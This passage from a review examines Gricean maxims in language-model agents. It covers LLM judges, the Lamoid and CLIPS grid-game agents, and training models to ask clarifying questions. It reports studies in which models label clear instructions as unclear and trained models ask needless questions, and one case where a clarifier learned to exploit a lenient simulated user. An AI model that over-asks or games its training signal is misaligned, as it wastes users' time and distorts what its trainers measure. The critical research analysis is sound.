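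The larger Llama model was most accurate on benevolence and least accurate on whether the language suited the recipient. When the researchers grouped replies by which requirement the model had marked as violated, its labels on every requirement were least accurate among the replies it had marked as going along with a harmful request. One example is the answer about cutting a car engine's wires, which the model called off topic. The model's explanation was mostly about what the assistant should have done instead, such as expressing concern about the user's intent.

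So the judgement of harm had affected the score for staying on topic. The explanation is better evidence of this than finding that the two violations often occur together, because it gives harm as the reason for a label about topic. Co-occurrence alone would not be enough, since a harmful reply can also be off topic. The size of the effect is less certain, because 50 hand-labelled conversations include few examples of each type of violation. These models are now old, but anyone can repeat the check on a new judge by giving it replies that are harmful and plainly on topic.

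Pawar and colleagues used an LLM judge on a much larger scale in June 2026. They collected about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums connected with seven countries and had three models answer each one. Llama-3.1-8B then labelled each answer yes or no for adherence to the maxims, with a separate prompt for each maxim. Separate prompts stop one maxim from affecting how the judge applies another, but they cannot remove a preference that the judge acquired in training.

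Two people checked the judge's labels on 150 replies, marking each label correct or incorrect. They accepted 94% and 92% of the labels for quality, 71% and 82% for quantity, and 71% and 84% for manner. For relation they accepted 51% and 73%, so they disagreed on at least 22% of those labels. All of these figures are probably too high, because someone who sees a label first may accept it even if she would have chosen the other one herself. The 150 replies also all came from Llama, so the check does not cover the judge's labels for the other two models. When the researchers tried Gemma as the judge on a test set, it agreed with Llama 73% of the time.

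The high figure for quality also needs a qualification. Under the prompt, the judge should pass a reply that provides explanations and fail one that expresses guesswork or states facts without explaining them. A well-explained falsehood could therefore score higher than a true statement given without explanation. Pawar and colleagues state that their maxim labels do not assess factual correctness, but a reader who sees only a column headed "quality" could easily assume that they do. Because of the maxims' Western bias, the researchers compare models only within a country.

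A judge can also be too strict. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) presents a program that interprets indirect remarks roughly as Grice described. A language model first checks each remark against nine assumptions taken from the maxims. In one of the paper's stories, someone asks Betsy how their friend Alex did in a talent show. She may answer that Alex sang a song (too little information), that Danny was excellent (irrelevant), or that Alex performed really well (a control that breaks no maxim).

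The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, flagged a violation almost every time. Even for the controls, it reported no violation less than 10% of the time. The researchers asked 91 people the same questions and excluded five who failed an attention check. Across all types of remark, people mostly reported no violation.

People were partly right to be reluctant, because each question concerned a single assumption, and an irrelevant remark need not also be unclear or false. But their answers also did not clearly separate one type of remark from another. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that such judgements may be hard to put into words. Another possible reason, on Grice's account, is that a listener who has worked out what Betsy meant may regard her as perfectly cooperative. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model and a current one might do better, but its results show why a judge needs testing on replies known to be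 fine, since without those controls the model's flags on the faulty remarks would have looked like success.

### Length and task outcome

A word count needs no judgement and gives the same result every time, but it helps assess little besides brevity and whether a reply contains too much information. The agent's reply about the jacket has ten words and the better version has eight, so a word count would barely distinguish them.

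Task outcome, such as whether the customer returned the jacket in time and how many messages it took, is closer to what people want from an agent. But she might have worked out the deadline herself, and a poor reply would then get credit for her effort. A more informative test is whether a reader who has only the agent's message can act on it correctly.

Outcomes can also improve for reasons unrelated to the maxims. The program by Tsvilodub and colleagues checks for violations, picks the most plausible one, generates several possible meanings and matches them to one of four interpretations. Averaged over three language models, it found the intended meaning more often than the same models answering in a single step. But most of the gain remained when the researchers removed the maxims or replaced them with irrelevant assumptions, such as that the answer is "relevant to building a house".

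The real maxims gave the best results by a small margin, but most of the benefit seems to have come from generating and comparing meanings. The version with GPT-3.5-turbo flagged nearly everything as a violation, yet someone who saw only the final accuracy might have concluded that the program detected violations well. Developers who add maxims to an agent's prompt can run the same kind of test by removing only the maxims.

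### From recognising a violation to avoiding one

A score for each maxim is most useful for comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks, with the same judge and scoring guide. If quantity violations fall from 30 to 10 per 100 replies and the other scores stay level, the developer has a good idea of what changed and which messages to read. A judge that is too strict may not distort this comparison if it is equally strict with both versions. The score is much less useful as an absolute grade, since the people and the model in the talent-show study would have graded the same remarks very differently.

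It also matters whether a score is about the model's own words or someone else's. Miehling and colleagues chose to test whether models could interpret the maxims, not whether they followed them. They argue that a model must be able to interpret a maxim accurately before it can satisfy it. That is reasonable for an agent that checks its own drafts against a written rule, but people seem not to need this ability. In a separate experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 285 people what the speakers in their stories meant. The participants chose the intended meaning more often than any other, although people given the labelling task had mostly reported no violation.

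Askari and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues (2024) on Chinese dialogues, in which most models showed the reverse pattern. They could pick the right interpretation of an implicature from a list but failed to produce it themselves. Writing a good reply is harder still, because the agent has to work out what a compliant answer should contain, which someone else has already decided in a forced-choice test.

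In the Reddit audit, Llama-3.1-8B's ability to apply the maxim of quantity as a judge did not carry over by itself to its writing. The model both wrote replies and judged them, and it rated its own replies below Gemma's on quantity in 19 of the 21 groups of questions that the researchers compared. It had the maxim in its prompt when it judged, but only an instruction to be helpful and answer directly when it wrote. It might have written better replies if it had been given the maxim then too.

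Tests of how well models understand implicatures are less direct evidence of how they speak. *Gricean Maxims in LLM Development*, a preliminary comparison from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, treats such understanding as a result of following Grice's norms. People who hear "some of the guests left" usually infer that not all of them did, and may call the sentence false if everyone left. The sentence is still literally true in that case, so "false" answers should become rarer when people or models are told to read literally. These answers fell by about 7% for people, 3% for GPT-3.5, 1.5% for GPT-4o, 1% for Claude Opus 4 and not at all for GPT-4.1.

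The researchers conclude that newer models have become worse at this, but differences of one to three per cent are weak grounds for a ranking, and their second experiment suggests the opposite. When the context made words like "some" matter, GPT-4.1 changed its answers by 24.6% and GPT-3.5 by only about 3%. In the discussion, they credit this result to GPT-4o, which contradicts the reported findings. Even a reliable ranking would only show how well these models interpret other people's remarks. Someone would have to score the messages an agent writes during real tasks against its records to find out whether it leaves out information its human partner needs.

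## An agent that checks human instructions against the maxims

An agent can use the maxims to check its human partner's instructions before acting on them. Saad and colleagues built agents that do this and presented them in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The agents, called Lamoids (a blend of "LLM" and "droid"), run on OpenAI's GPT-4. To test whether the maxims improve work on a shared task, the researchers compared a Lamoid that has the maxims in its prompt with one that does not.

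The task is Doors, Keys and Gems, the grid game with locked doors. The human player wants one particular gem but does not tell the agent which. Each key opens one door of its own colour, and the agent helps by fetching keys or unlocking doors. The player gives a single instruction, such as "Pick up the red key." The agent then has to decide whether following it on this grid would get the player to a gem.

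### Four faults and two responses

A Lamoid first applies the norms in its prompt to the player's words. It compares her instruction with the grid and names the maxim, if any, that the instruction breaks. A fifth rule, which Saad and colleagues call the inference norm, then determines how the agent responds to the violation.

| Fault in the instruction | Maxim | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
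| Incomplete | Quantity | The player asks for one blue key, but two blue doors stand in her way. | Works out what is missing and fetches it |
| Invalid | Quality | She asks for a blue key, and the grid has none. | Asks her to clarify and offers valid alternatives |
| Irrelevant | Relation | "Can you dance?" | Asks her to clarify and suggests useful keys or doors |
| Ambiguous | Manner | She asks for a red door to be unlocked, and two are equally far away. | Asks which she means and lists the best options |

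If the instruction breaks no maxim, the agent carries it out. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) derives a similar link between the maxims and workable instructions for a block-building task, and uses "flouting" to mean any violation.

The inference norm comes from Grice's account of implicature, but unlike Grice's listener, a Lamoid doesn't consider why the player spoke as she did. It repairs the plan or asks a question. If she said "Can you dance?" sarcastically because the agent was standing idle, the agent would treat the remark as a stray request. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out sarcasm, humour and emotion.

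They also stretch Grice's maxim of quality a little, because a request for a missing key rests on a false belief but is not itself false.

The line between quantity and manner is harder to draw. Saad and colleagues count "Can you grab that notebook?" as a violation of quantity, but in an example in their prompt, "Pick up the yellow key" violates manner because there are two yellow keys. These look like the same fault. The agent acts on requests that violate quantity but asks about those that violate manner, so the classification determines whether it chooses a key or asks which one to pick up.

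The agent also has to guess the player's goal before it can choose a label. A request for one red key is complete if she wants a gem behind one red door, and incomplete if the gem is behind two. So the agent makes its most important inference while checking for violations, before the inference norm applies. If it guesses the wrong gem, it may also choose the wrong label.

### The prompt and its fourteen examples

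Saad and colleagues put all of this into one prompt with four parts.

1. **The shared situation.** This part describes the game, the two roles and the goal. It gives the grid twice, as a matrix of letters and as a list of coordinates and totals, because language models often struggled to read grids. It also contains rules of play, such as collecting keys before unlocking doors, and reminders to consider what the player knows and wants.
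2. **The norms.** Each maxim appears as a rule about instructions on a grid, with an example. A procedure for handling each type of violation follows.
3. **The answer template.** The model first fills in a field headed "Norm", where it names the violation and gives its reasoning step by step. It then fills in a field headed "Response", which is the message to the player.
4. **The examples.** Fourteen worked examples show instructions with both fields completed. Saad and colleagues settled on 14 by trial.

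A comparison version leaves out the normative elements. Its template has only the "Response" field but still asks for step-by-step reasoning there. According to the paper's supplement, its examples are "Exactly like the above but without Norm".

In both versions the model describes in words what it would do. Saad and colleagues first wanted it to produce the actions directly, but GPT-4 was not good enough at finding paths.

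### One request handled twice

In one published case, the player asks, "Can you pass me the red keys?" The grid has three red keys and two red doors.

The agent with norms labels this a violation of quantity, because the player has not said how many keys she wants. It supposes that she wants a particular gem, notes that she must open two red doors to reach it, and concludes that she needs two keys. It replies that it will collect the two nearest red keys and pass them to her.

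The agent without norms counts the same keys and doors and infers that the player wants one of the two gems behind the red doors. But it fetches only the nearest key and tells her to use it on either door. She would open one red door and be stuck at the next.

Saad and colleagues gave the response with norms full marks for relevance and clarity. The other response got 0 for relevance and 0.75 for clarity.

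The label for the fault in this case is debatable, because the quantity norm in the prompt also includes the rule that requests for several keys are generally clear, and "the red keys" could mean all three. But the label did not affect whether the player got her gem. The agent helped her by counting the doors on the way to the gem before deciding how many keys to fetch.

In a second published case, the player's instruction violates no maxim. She asks for the red key, the grid has exactly one, and both agents fetch it and pass it to her. The agent without norms goes wrong only afterwards, when it names a door she cannot reach because another door blocks it. The agent with norms correctly reported no violation, so the norms cannot have helped here by exposing one.

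### What the experiment found

The 25 grids come from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). Saad and colleagues wrote 55 instructions for them: 20 clear, 5 incomplete, 11 invalid, 6 irrelevant and 13 ambiguous. Both versions of the agent responded to all 55, and the first author scored the responses.

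| Measure | With norms | Without norms |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 95.27% | 74.73% |
| Relevance | 96.36% | 76.36% |
| Clarity | 96.82% | 80.91% |
| Accuracy of the options offered | 97.74% | 90.74% |
| Average number of options | 2.55 | 2.70 |
| Average length of response (characters) | 228 | 401 |

Task accuracy is the share of the correct actions that the agent included in its description. Relevance and clarity are average scores on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Options are the alternatives the agent lists when it asks a clarification question.

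Chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as those in task accuracy, relevance, clarity and length (p = 0.002 for clarity and below 0.001 for the others). The difference in the accuracy of the options is less certain, with p = 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It also seems to rest on only about 15 or 16 pairs of responses. This estimate comes from the effect size of 0.51 and the p-value, and it assumes that the effect size equals the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs, as it does for task accuracy and length. Since 30 of the instructions (the invalid, irrelevant and ambiguous ones) called for a question, the number of pairs may be low because at least one version often acted when it should have asked.

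The agent with norms labelled 52 of the 55 instructions correctly. Its only weak score was a precision of 0.63 for quantity, meaning that 63% of the instructions it called incomplete really were. It found all 5 incomplete instructions and recognised 17 of the 20 clear ones (85%). It must have wrongly called the other 3 clear instructions incomplete, since 5 / (5 + 3) = 0.625.

When an instruction is incomplete, a Lamoid does more than the player said. A mistake of this kind therefore doesn't make her answer an extra question, but the agent may bring keys she doesn't need. Saad and colleagues do not report what the agent did in the three cases.

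The agent's perfect scores on invalid and irrelevant instructions are less impressive than they look. It can detect a request for a missing key by checking the list of objects in its prompt, and the prompt twice gives "Can you dance?" as an example of irrelevance.

Saad and colleagues publish only overall task accuracy, so we can't tell how it varied with the type of instruction. If the norms work by exposing faults in instructions, most of the gain should come from the 35 unclear ones. A similar gain on the clear instructions would point to another cause.

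### Why the gain may not come from the maxims

The scoring is a weakness because it depends on one person who helped design the agent. Saad and colleagues mention no second rater and no attempt to hide which version produced a response. Their measures also overlap. In the red keys case, the agent without norms got 0 for relevance because it fetched too few keys, although its response was entirely about the keys she had asked for. It also lost marks for clarity because it had misread her intention. Three of the gains in the table therefore partly count the same mistakes.

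No live person took part either. Saad and colleagues scripted the instructions, so nobody answered the agent's questions. A question could score well if it listed the right options, even if a real player would not have found it useful. For the 30 instructions that call for a question, the exchange ends before the player gets near a gem.

The prompt also closely matches the test. Its example for the quantity norm is a grid with two blue doors and three blue keys, where the player asks for one key and the agent should bring two. The red-key case is nearly the same problem in another colour. Saad and colleagues describe the work on the prompt as extensive and laborious, and they accept that this much tuning would be impractical for broader tasks.

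In the prompt printed in the supplement, the instruction to be answered is "Pick up the red key." One of the worked examples has the same instruction, and its keys, doors and gem have the same coordinates as those on the grid to be solved, so the prompt contains the answer. This overlap may exist only in the printed illustration, because the prompt describes the examples as coming from different grids. It would also have helped both versions, since they shared the examples. But it is another reason not to expect 95% accuracy on a new grid.

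The most serious problem is the extra field for reasoning. A language model's earlier output influences what it writes next. The agent with norms works out how many doors are in the way before it begins its response, while the agent without norms has to reason and respond in the same field. The supplement shows that the researchers removed the "Norm" entries from the examples this second agent learns from and left the responses unchanged, so those examples also lost much of their reasoning.

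Besides the maxims, the version with norms adds a place to think first, examples of such thinking, and, in the second part of the prompt, procedures for deciding when to act and when to ask. Any of these could have raised its accuracy.

The extra field also affects the comparison of length. Saad and colleagues suggest that the responses were shorter because the agent followed the quantity norm. But in their prompt this norm concerns how much the player's instruction contains, and it does not ask the agent to be brief. A simpler explanation may be that the agent moved text into the "Norm" field, which the researchers did not measure. In the case of the red keys, the agent with norms wrote 615 characters, with 237 in the response and 378 in the "Norm" field, while the agent without norms wrote 434 in total.

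A player who sees only the response still benefits from the shorter message. But developers could probably get the same benefit from any prompt that separates the agent's reasoning from its reply.

### Controls that would isolate the maxims

The obvious way to separate the maxims from the extra reasoning is to test every combination of the two.

| | No separate field for reasoning | Separate field for reasoning |
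|---|---|---|
| **No maxims in the prompt** | Tested: 74.73% task accuracy | Not tested |
| **Maxims in the prompt** | Not tested | Tested: 95.27% task accuracy |

The most useful missing version is the one at the top right. It could have a field headed "Reasoning", where the model would state which gem the player probably wants and count the doors and keys. Its examples would need as much reasoning as those in the version with norms. If this agent also reached about 95%, the maxims would have added little.

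The researchers should also test a version that keeps the procedures but drops the maxims. Its prompt would tell the agent to fetch whatever is missing, and to ask when an object does not exist or when two objects fit equally well. A developer could write these rules without knowing Grice's work. To compare length fairly, the researchers would also have to count everything each version writes.

*Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) used controls of this kind on a different task. Six models answered 520 multiple-choice questions about what a speaker meant or why they spoke as they did. In one question, a woman points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband whether he is going out. GPT-4o's results follow.

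| What the prompt contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A summary of Grice's theory | 94.0% |
| An instruction to follow Grice's theory, without a summary | 90.2% |
| The name of an invented theory, without a summary | 90.0% |
| An instruction to think step by step | 87.7% |
| An instruction to make a plan and carry it out | 86.9% |
| A summary of the same invented theory | 86.9% |
| An instruction to follow graph theory | 84.0% |

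According to the invented theory, what a remark means depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. Naming this theory helped GPT-4o about as much as naming Grice's, so mentioning Grice seems to have no special effect. Grice's theory helped more when the prompt summarized it, and the summary beat every control in all six models. Output length correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.21), which is evidence against the idea that the summary helped only by making the models write more.

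This result is more favourable to the maxims than the test by Tsvilodub and colleagues, in which most of the improvement remained after they removed the maxims. But it does not settle the question for Lamoids. Sato and colleagues tested how well models recover an implied meaning, and their summary explains how listeners do that. A player who asks for one key too few has usually left out a detail rather than implied something, and the agent can supply that detail by looking at the grid.

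### Inferring the goal from movements and words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had designed the grids for an agent that never decides which maxim an instruction breaks. Their program, called CLIPS, considers each gem in turn and estimates how likely the player would be to move and speak as she did if she wanted that gem. In simplified form, it combines these estimates by Bayes' rule:

P(gem | movements, words) ∝ P(gem) × P(movements | gem) × P(words | gem)

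The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. It works in five steps.

1. It starts with the same probability for each of the four gems.
2. For each gem, it computes a joint plan that would get the player there at low cost, with the agent's help.
3. It compares the player's actual movements with each plan. The model assumes that she tends to take cheap steps but sometimes makes mistakes, so the probability of a step is proportional to exp(−β × cost). The larger β is, the more reliably she chooses the cheapest step.
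4. It selects up to three important actions from each plan, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to express those actions in the words she used.
5. It chooses the agent's action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over all the gems, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose there are only two gems, and the player is equally likely to want either. Gem A needs a red and a blue key, and gem B needs only a red key. She walks towards the blue key and says, "Can you get the red key?" She would walk that way with probability 0.6 if she wanted A and 0.1 if she wanted B. She would make that request with probability 0.4 if she wanted A, since she might have asked for the blue key instead, and 0.8 if she wanted B. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 for B, so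 the probability that she wants A is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 75%. An agent that considered only her words would have given B a probability of about 67%.

The agent does not use its own movements as evidence of what the player wants. Otherwise, if it had been standing still, it might infer that she wanted a gem she could reach without help.

CLIPS is in some ways closer to Grice than a Lamoid is, because it assumes that people follow something like the maxim of quantity when they speak. Under this assumption, the player mentions useful parts of her plan and keeps the message short, so it is normal for her to name only one of two keys. A Lamoid records the same request as a violation. Both agents would fetch the second key, but CLIPS needs no rule about incomplete instructions to do so.

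Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on 30 grid problems and asked 100 people to judge 15 problems each. The people and the programs estimated which gem the player wanted and chose how to help. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right forms that were chosen.

| Method | Probability given to the right gem | Precision | Recall |
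|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS with words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS with movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Guessing among the four gems would give the right one a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, inferred goals little better than chance. A program that took instructions literally and carried them out as efficiently as possible chose the right help with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.54. CLIPS's judgements also correlated closely with the average human judgement (0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help). On 25 simulated household tasks, such as setting a table, CLIPS again did better than the versions that used only words or only movements.

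The large effect of movements suggests a gap in the Lamoid's design. The template that Saad and colleagues publish includes the player's instruction but not where she has been walking. An agent that had watched her walk towards one of two doors might understand some instructions that a Lamoid has to call ambiguous.

GPT-4V's poor result also suggests that the prompt can matter a lot. GPT-4V received the rules and a picture of the grid, with no examples, and chose 37% of the right forms of help. The GPT-4 agent of Saad and colleagues received coordinates in text and 14 examples, and described about 75% of the correct actions even without norms. The instructions and scoring also differ, so this comparison is only a hint. But if the prompt's layout and examples can make such a large difference, they could explain a gain of 20 points without the maxims.

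The two agents handle ambiguity differently. When the player asks for a red door and there are two, a Lamoid should ask which one she means. In a similar case, CLIPS unlocks the door that leads towards both of the gems she might want. This spares her a question and is a good choice when a wrong guess adds only a few steps.

CLIPS needs a list of every possible goal and a planning program that can work out how to reach each one, which is feasible for four gems but not for drafting a letter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every possibility becomes impractical as the number of goals grows, and that their agent cannot ask questions. They also tested only instructions that were ambiguous or left something out. A Lamoid is better equipped to handle a request for a key that does not exist. In CLIPS, the player's words would fit every plan badly, but the probabilities would still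 have to add up to 1, so the program would favour some gem and start helping her towards it without telling her about the missing key.

### A follow-up with newer models

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, returned to the same game with an agent called Tomcat. They ran it on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B, and had 52 students take the agent's role for comparison. The agent now received the player's movements as well as her words. Of the 20 problems, set on 16 of the grids, 8 had clear instructions, 6 had incomplete ones and 6 had ambiguous ones. They left out invalid and irrelevant instructions because they considered them less typical of cooperative work.

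The researchers compared a shorter prompt, with two problems worked through in detail, and a longer one, with seven examples of step-by-step reasoning and some extra rules. No two versions of Tomcat differed only in whether they had the maxims, so this was not a replication of the Lamoid study. The table shows how often each agent identified the gem the player wanted.

| Agent | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
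|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |

The students identified the right gem 80% of the time. Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can perform comparably to people, but this is true only with the longer prompt. The students received nearly the same information as the shorter prompt gave the models, and they did considerably better than the models did with that prompt.

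With only 20 problems, the difference between the prompts is statistically significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.039) but not for the other two models. Still, GPT-4o's 35-point gain from examples of reasoning and rules about the game makes it more plausible that these, and not the maxims, produced much of the Lamoid's 20-point gain. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, chose equally good actions with either prompt. Many newer models also reason first, so a separate field for reasoning might help them less than it helped GPT-4.

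The follow-up also shows that more than one model called clear instructions unclear. The published precision and recall imply that, with the longer prompt, GPT-4o misjudged 5 of the 8 clear instructions and DeepSeek-R1 misjudged 4, although Saad and colleagues write that the two models did this "occasionally". With the shorter prompt, all three models called every clear instruction unclear, so an agent that asked a question whenever it gave that label would have interrupted its human partner after every clear instruction.

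## Choosing between asking a question and acting on a guess

Asking about every unclear instruction wastes the human partner's time, but an agent that never asks will sometimes do the wrong job. The Lamoid always fills in incomplete instructions and asks about the other faults, regardless of how likely a guess is to be right or how serious a wrong guess would be.

### When a question is worth asking

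A question is worth asking when it prevents more expected loss than it causes. Suppose a manager asks an agent to update "the sales report", and she is equally likely to mean either of two files. Working on the wrong file would waste ten minutes, while a question would take one minute of her time. Guessing would waste an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 minutes. Asking would prevent that loss and save four minutes on average.

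Now suppose she updates one of the files every Friday, today is Friday, and the agent is 95% sure she means that one. Guessing would lose an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, which is less than the one minute a question takes. With these times, the agent should ask only when it is less than 90% sure.

The harm a wrong guess would do matters as much as its likelihood. If choosing the wrong file would overwrite work that takes five hours to redo, even a 5% chance of error means an average loss of 15 minutes, and the agent should ask. A question so vague that it has only an even chance of revealing the right file would prevent only half that loss. If the agent can see which file the user opened last week, it should look there before interrupting her.

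*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks of asking during a long task. The question breaks the person's concentration, the work stops until she replies, and too many questions reduce her trust. The paper states the same rule as an ideal but leaves combining a question's value and drawbacks in one calculation to future work. Researchers who train models to ask have mostly focused on the value of questions.

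### Information gain

One way to put a number on what a question achieves is to measure how far the answer reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible goals, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 1 bit when two files are equally likely and about 0.29 bits when one of them is 95% likely. The information gain of an answer is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. An agent choosing a question doesn't yet know the answer, so it would have to average the gain over all the answers the person might give. This average is the expected information gain.

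Information gain can differ from a question's value to the task. Learning which report the manager means provides one bit of information whether a mistake would waste ten minutes or ten seconds. An answer can also be informative about something that makes no difference to the task. Information gain is attractive for training because a program can score a question as soon as the answer arrives, before the agent finishes the job.

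### Rewarding a question by its answer

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) presents a training method called CIGAsk. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task repeatedly, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. The tasks are questions, some of them ambiguous, about financial tables, passages of text and general knowledge.

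1. The model makes five attempts at each question. In each it can reason, ask for clarification up to three times, and answer.
2. When it asks, GPT-4o plays the user. GPT-4o knows what the user meant and replies briefly, without giving the answer away.
3. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, calculates how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply and without it. The difference between the two logarithms, kept within limits and multiplied by 0.3, is the reward for the question.
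4. When the attempt ends, the program scores the final answer by its overlap with the correct one. It also rewards the decision to ask. Asking about an ambiguous question earns 0.3, and failing to ask about one costs 0.3. Asking about a clear question costs 0.3, and answering it directly earns nothing extra.
5. The program compares the five attempts and adjusts the model.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.6 with it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 1.10, so the question earns a reward of 0.33. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the question earns zero. This reward is simpler than expected information gain because the trainer already knows the correct answer and can ignore the others.

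In one test case, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. A model that had been prompted but not trained to clarify asked for more context. The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which year the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly.

Li and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with one or both of the new rewards removed. The table shows results on 1,952 questions about financial tables. It also includes the untrained model, prompted to choose between asking and answering. The answer score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer.

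| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| No reward for deciding when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| No reward for what the reply reveals | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither reward | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Prompt only | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |

The last row is relevant to putting norms in a prompt. This model was told to clarify when a question was ambiguous, yet it asked more often when the question was clear. The model is small and old, so the result does not extend to current ones, but it shows that telling a model to ask when necessary does not enable it to judge when that is.

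The trained model also asks too much. Only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, then out of 100 questions the model asks about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about six in ten of its clarifying questions are unnecessary. The method does not always lead to such heavy over-asking. When Li and colleagues applied it to another model, Gemma-2-9B, that model asked about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, and its answer score was nearly as high (0.774). But each figure comes from a single training run, and it is unclear why the two models differ so much.

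### A clarifier for agents that use tools

Unlike CIGAsk, which answers questions, an agent changes things as it works. Deng, Li and colleagues trained a separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on an agent's behalf (*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, June 2026). They used τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. After each action by the agent, the small model reads the record so far and either asks the customer a question or stays silent.

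1. The clarifier proposes several questions at the same point in a conversation.
2. A simulated customer answers each of them.
3. The clarifier's own model calculates the average log-probability of the words in a written statement of the customer's true goal, before and after each exchange. The increase is the reward.
4. Silence changes nothing and earns zero, so a question that only adds clutter scores worse than silence.

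One customer wanted to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. When the clarifier asked her to confirm the exchange, she repeated herself, and the average log-probability fell from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. When it asked how she wanted to pay, she gave the gift card number, the average rose to −2.62, and the reward was 0.65.

Deng and colleagues first trained the clarifier with a simulated customer that revealed the next piece of its hidden goal whenever it was asked if there was anything else, so the clarifier learned to keep asking that. They then trained with a stricter customer, which answers vague questions with replies like "No, that's all."

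The two methods use different models to score questions. Deng and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, so that the reward reflects its own uncertainty, while CIGAsk uses a frozen copy. When Li and colleagues had the model in training do the scoring in CIGAsk, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. They think the scores drift as the model changes. Their result comes from one run on a different task, but it is the only direct comparison of the two designs here, and it favours the frozen copy.

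With the trained clarifier, average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.0%, with 1.2 questions asked per task. Deng and colleagues report a gain of 3.7 percentage points, but the results they list for each agent average out to a gain of 3.4. The test was also small, with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so a single airline task changes the airline success rate by two percentage points.

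Clarifying vague requests could help the agent built on Qwen3-8B only a little. It succeeded 15.4% of the time when the customer was vague, 17.8% when it also had the clarifier, and 18.0% when she stated everything in her first message. Most of its failures therefore had nothing to do with unclear requests.

Rewarding questions for seeming good worked badly on airline tasks. When an LLM judge's quality rankings replaced the information reward, the same agent's score on those tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% when no questions were asked. On shop tasks, it did as well as it had with the information reward (18.3%).

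A good question can also come too late to help. One passenger who asked for an upgrade gave a budget of "up to $600" without saying whether that covered the upgrade alone or the whole trip. The clarifier asked only after the agent had bought the upgrade. Because this clarifier always asks after the agent acts, it cannot prevent a mistake in the first irreversible step.

### Which missing facts matter

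A programmer who reports a bug may omit several things at once, and an agent can't reasonably ask about them all. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) measured which omissions reduce an agent's success the most. They took 500 real bug reports and other requests from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and had GPT-5 rewrite each one three times with different kinds of information removed. On a sample of 700 rewrites, an agent running Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of the tasks, compared with 43.8% with the full descriptions.

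To divide the blame among kinds of information, the study used Shapley values, which estimate what each kind adds by averaging over the combinations in which it appears. Information about the error, such as the message or the crash location, scored highest at 0.183, followed by details of how to write the fix at 0.098. Descriptions of the correct behaviour scored 0.057, perhaps because they give an agent a goal but not a place to look. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

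Vijayvargiya and colleagues also conclude that the information people omit most often is not the most valuable, but their evidence is inconsistent. In their text, the correct behaviour is missing from 65% of badly specified reports and error information from 33%, but in their table the figures are reversed. If the table is right, the information people omit most often is also the most valuable, and an agent has less need for special training to find it.

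An agent can ask for the right fact and still get no useful answer because the user doesn't know it. Someone who reports a bug can paste an error message but probably can't describe the internal state of a cache. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the requested information was in the original report but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to be specific and narrow, to concern something the user could see or copy, and to suggest an action such as running a command. As models asked more questions, the share of answerable ones fell and success levelled off. The researchers suggest that the extra answers give the agent useless material, which offsets whatever it learns from them.

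CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, was then trained to ask questions before the agent starts work. Its reward depends on four checks, applied in order: the questions must not ask for information already in the report, must not be stock phrases, must be ones the user could answer, and must concern the kinds of information with high Shapley values. A set of questions that fails one check gets no reward from the later ones. The results below come from 250 tasks.

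| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
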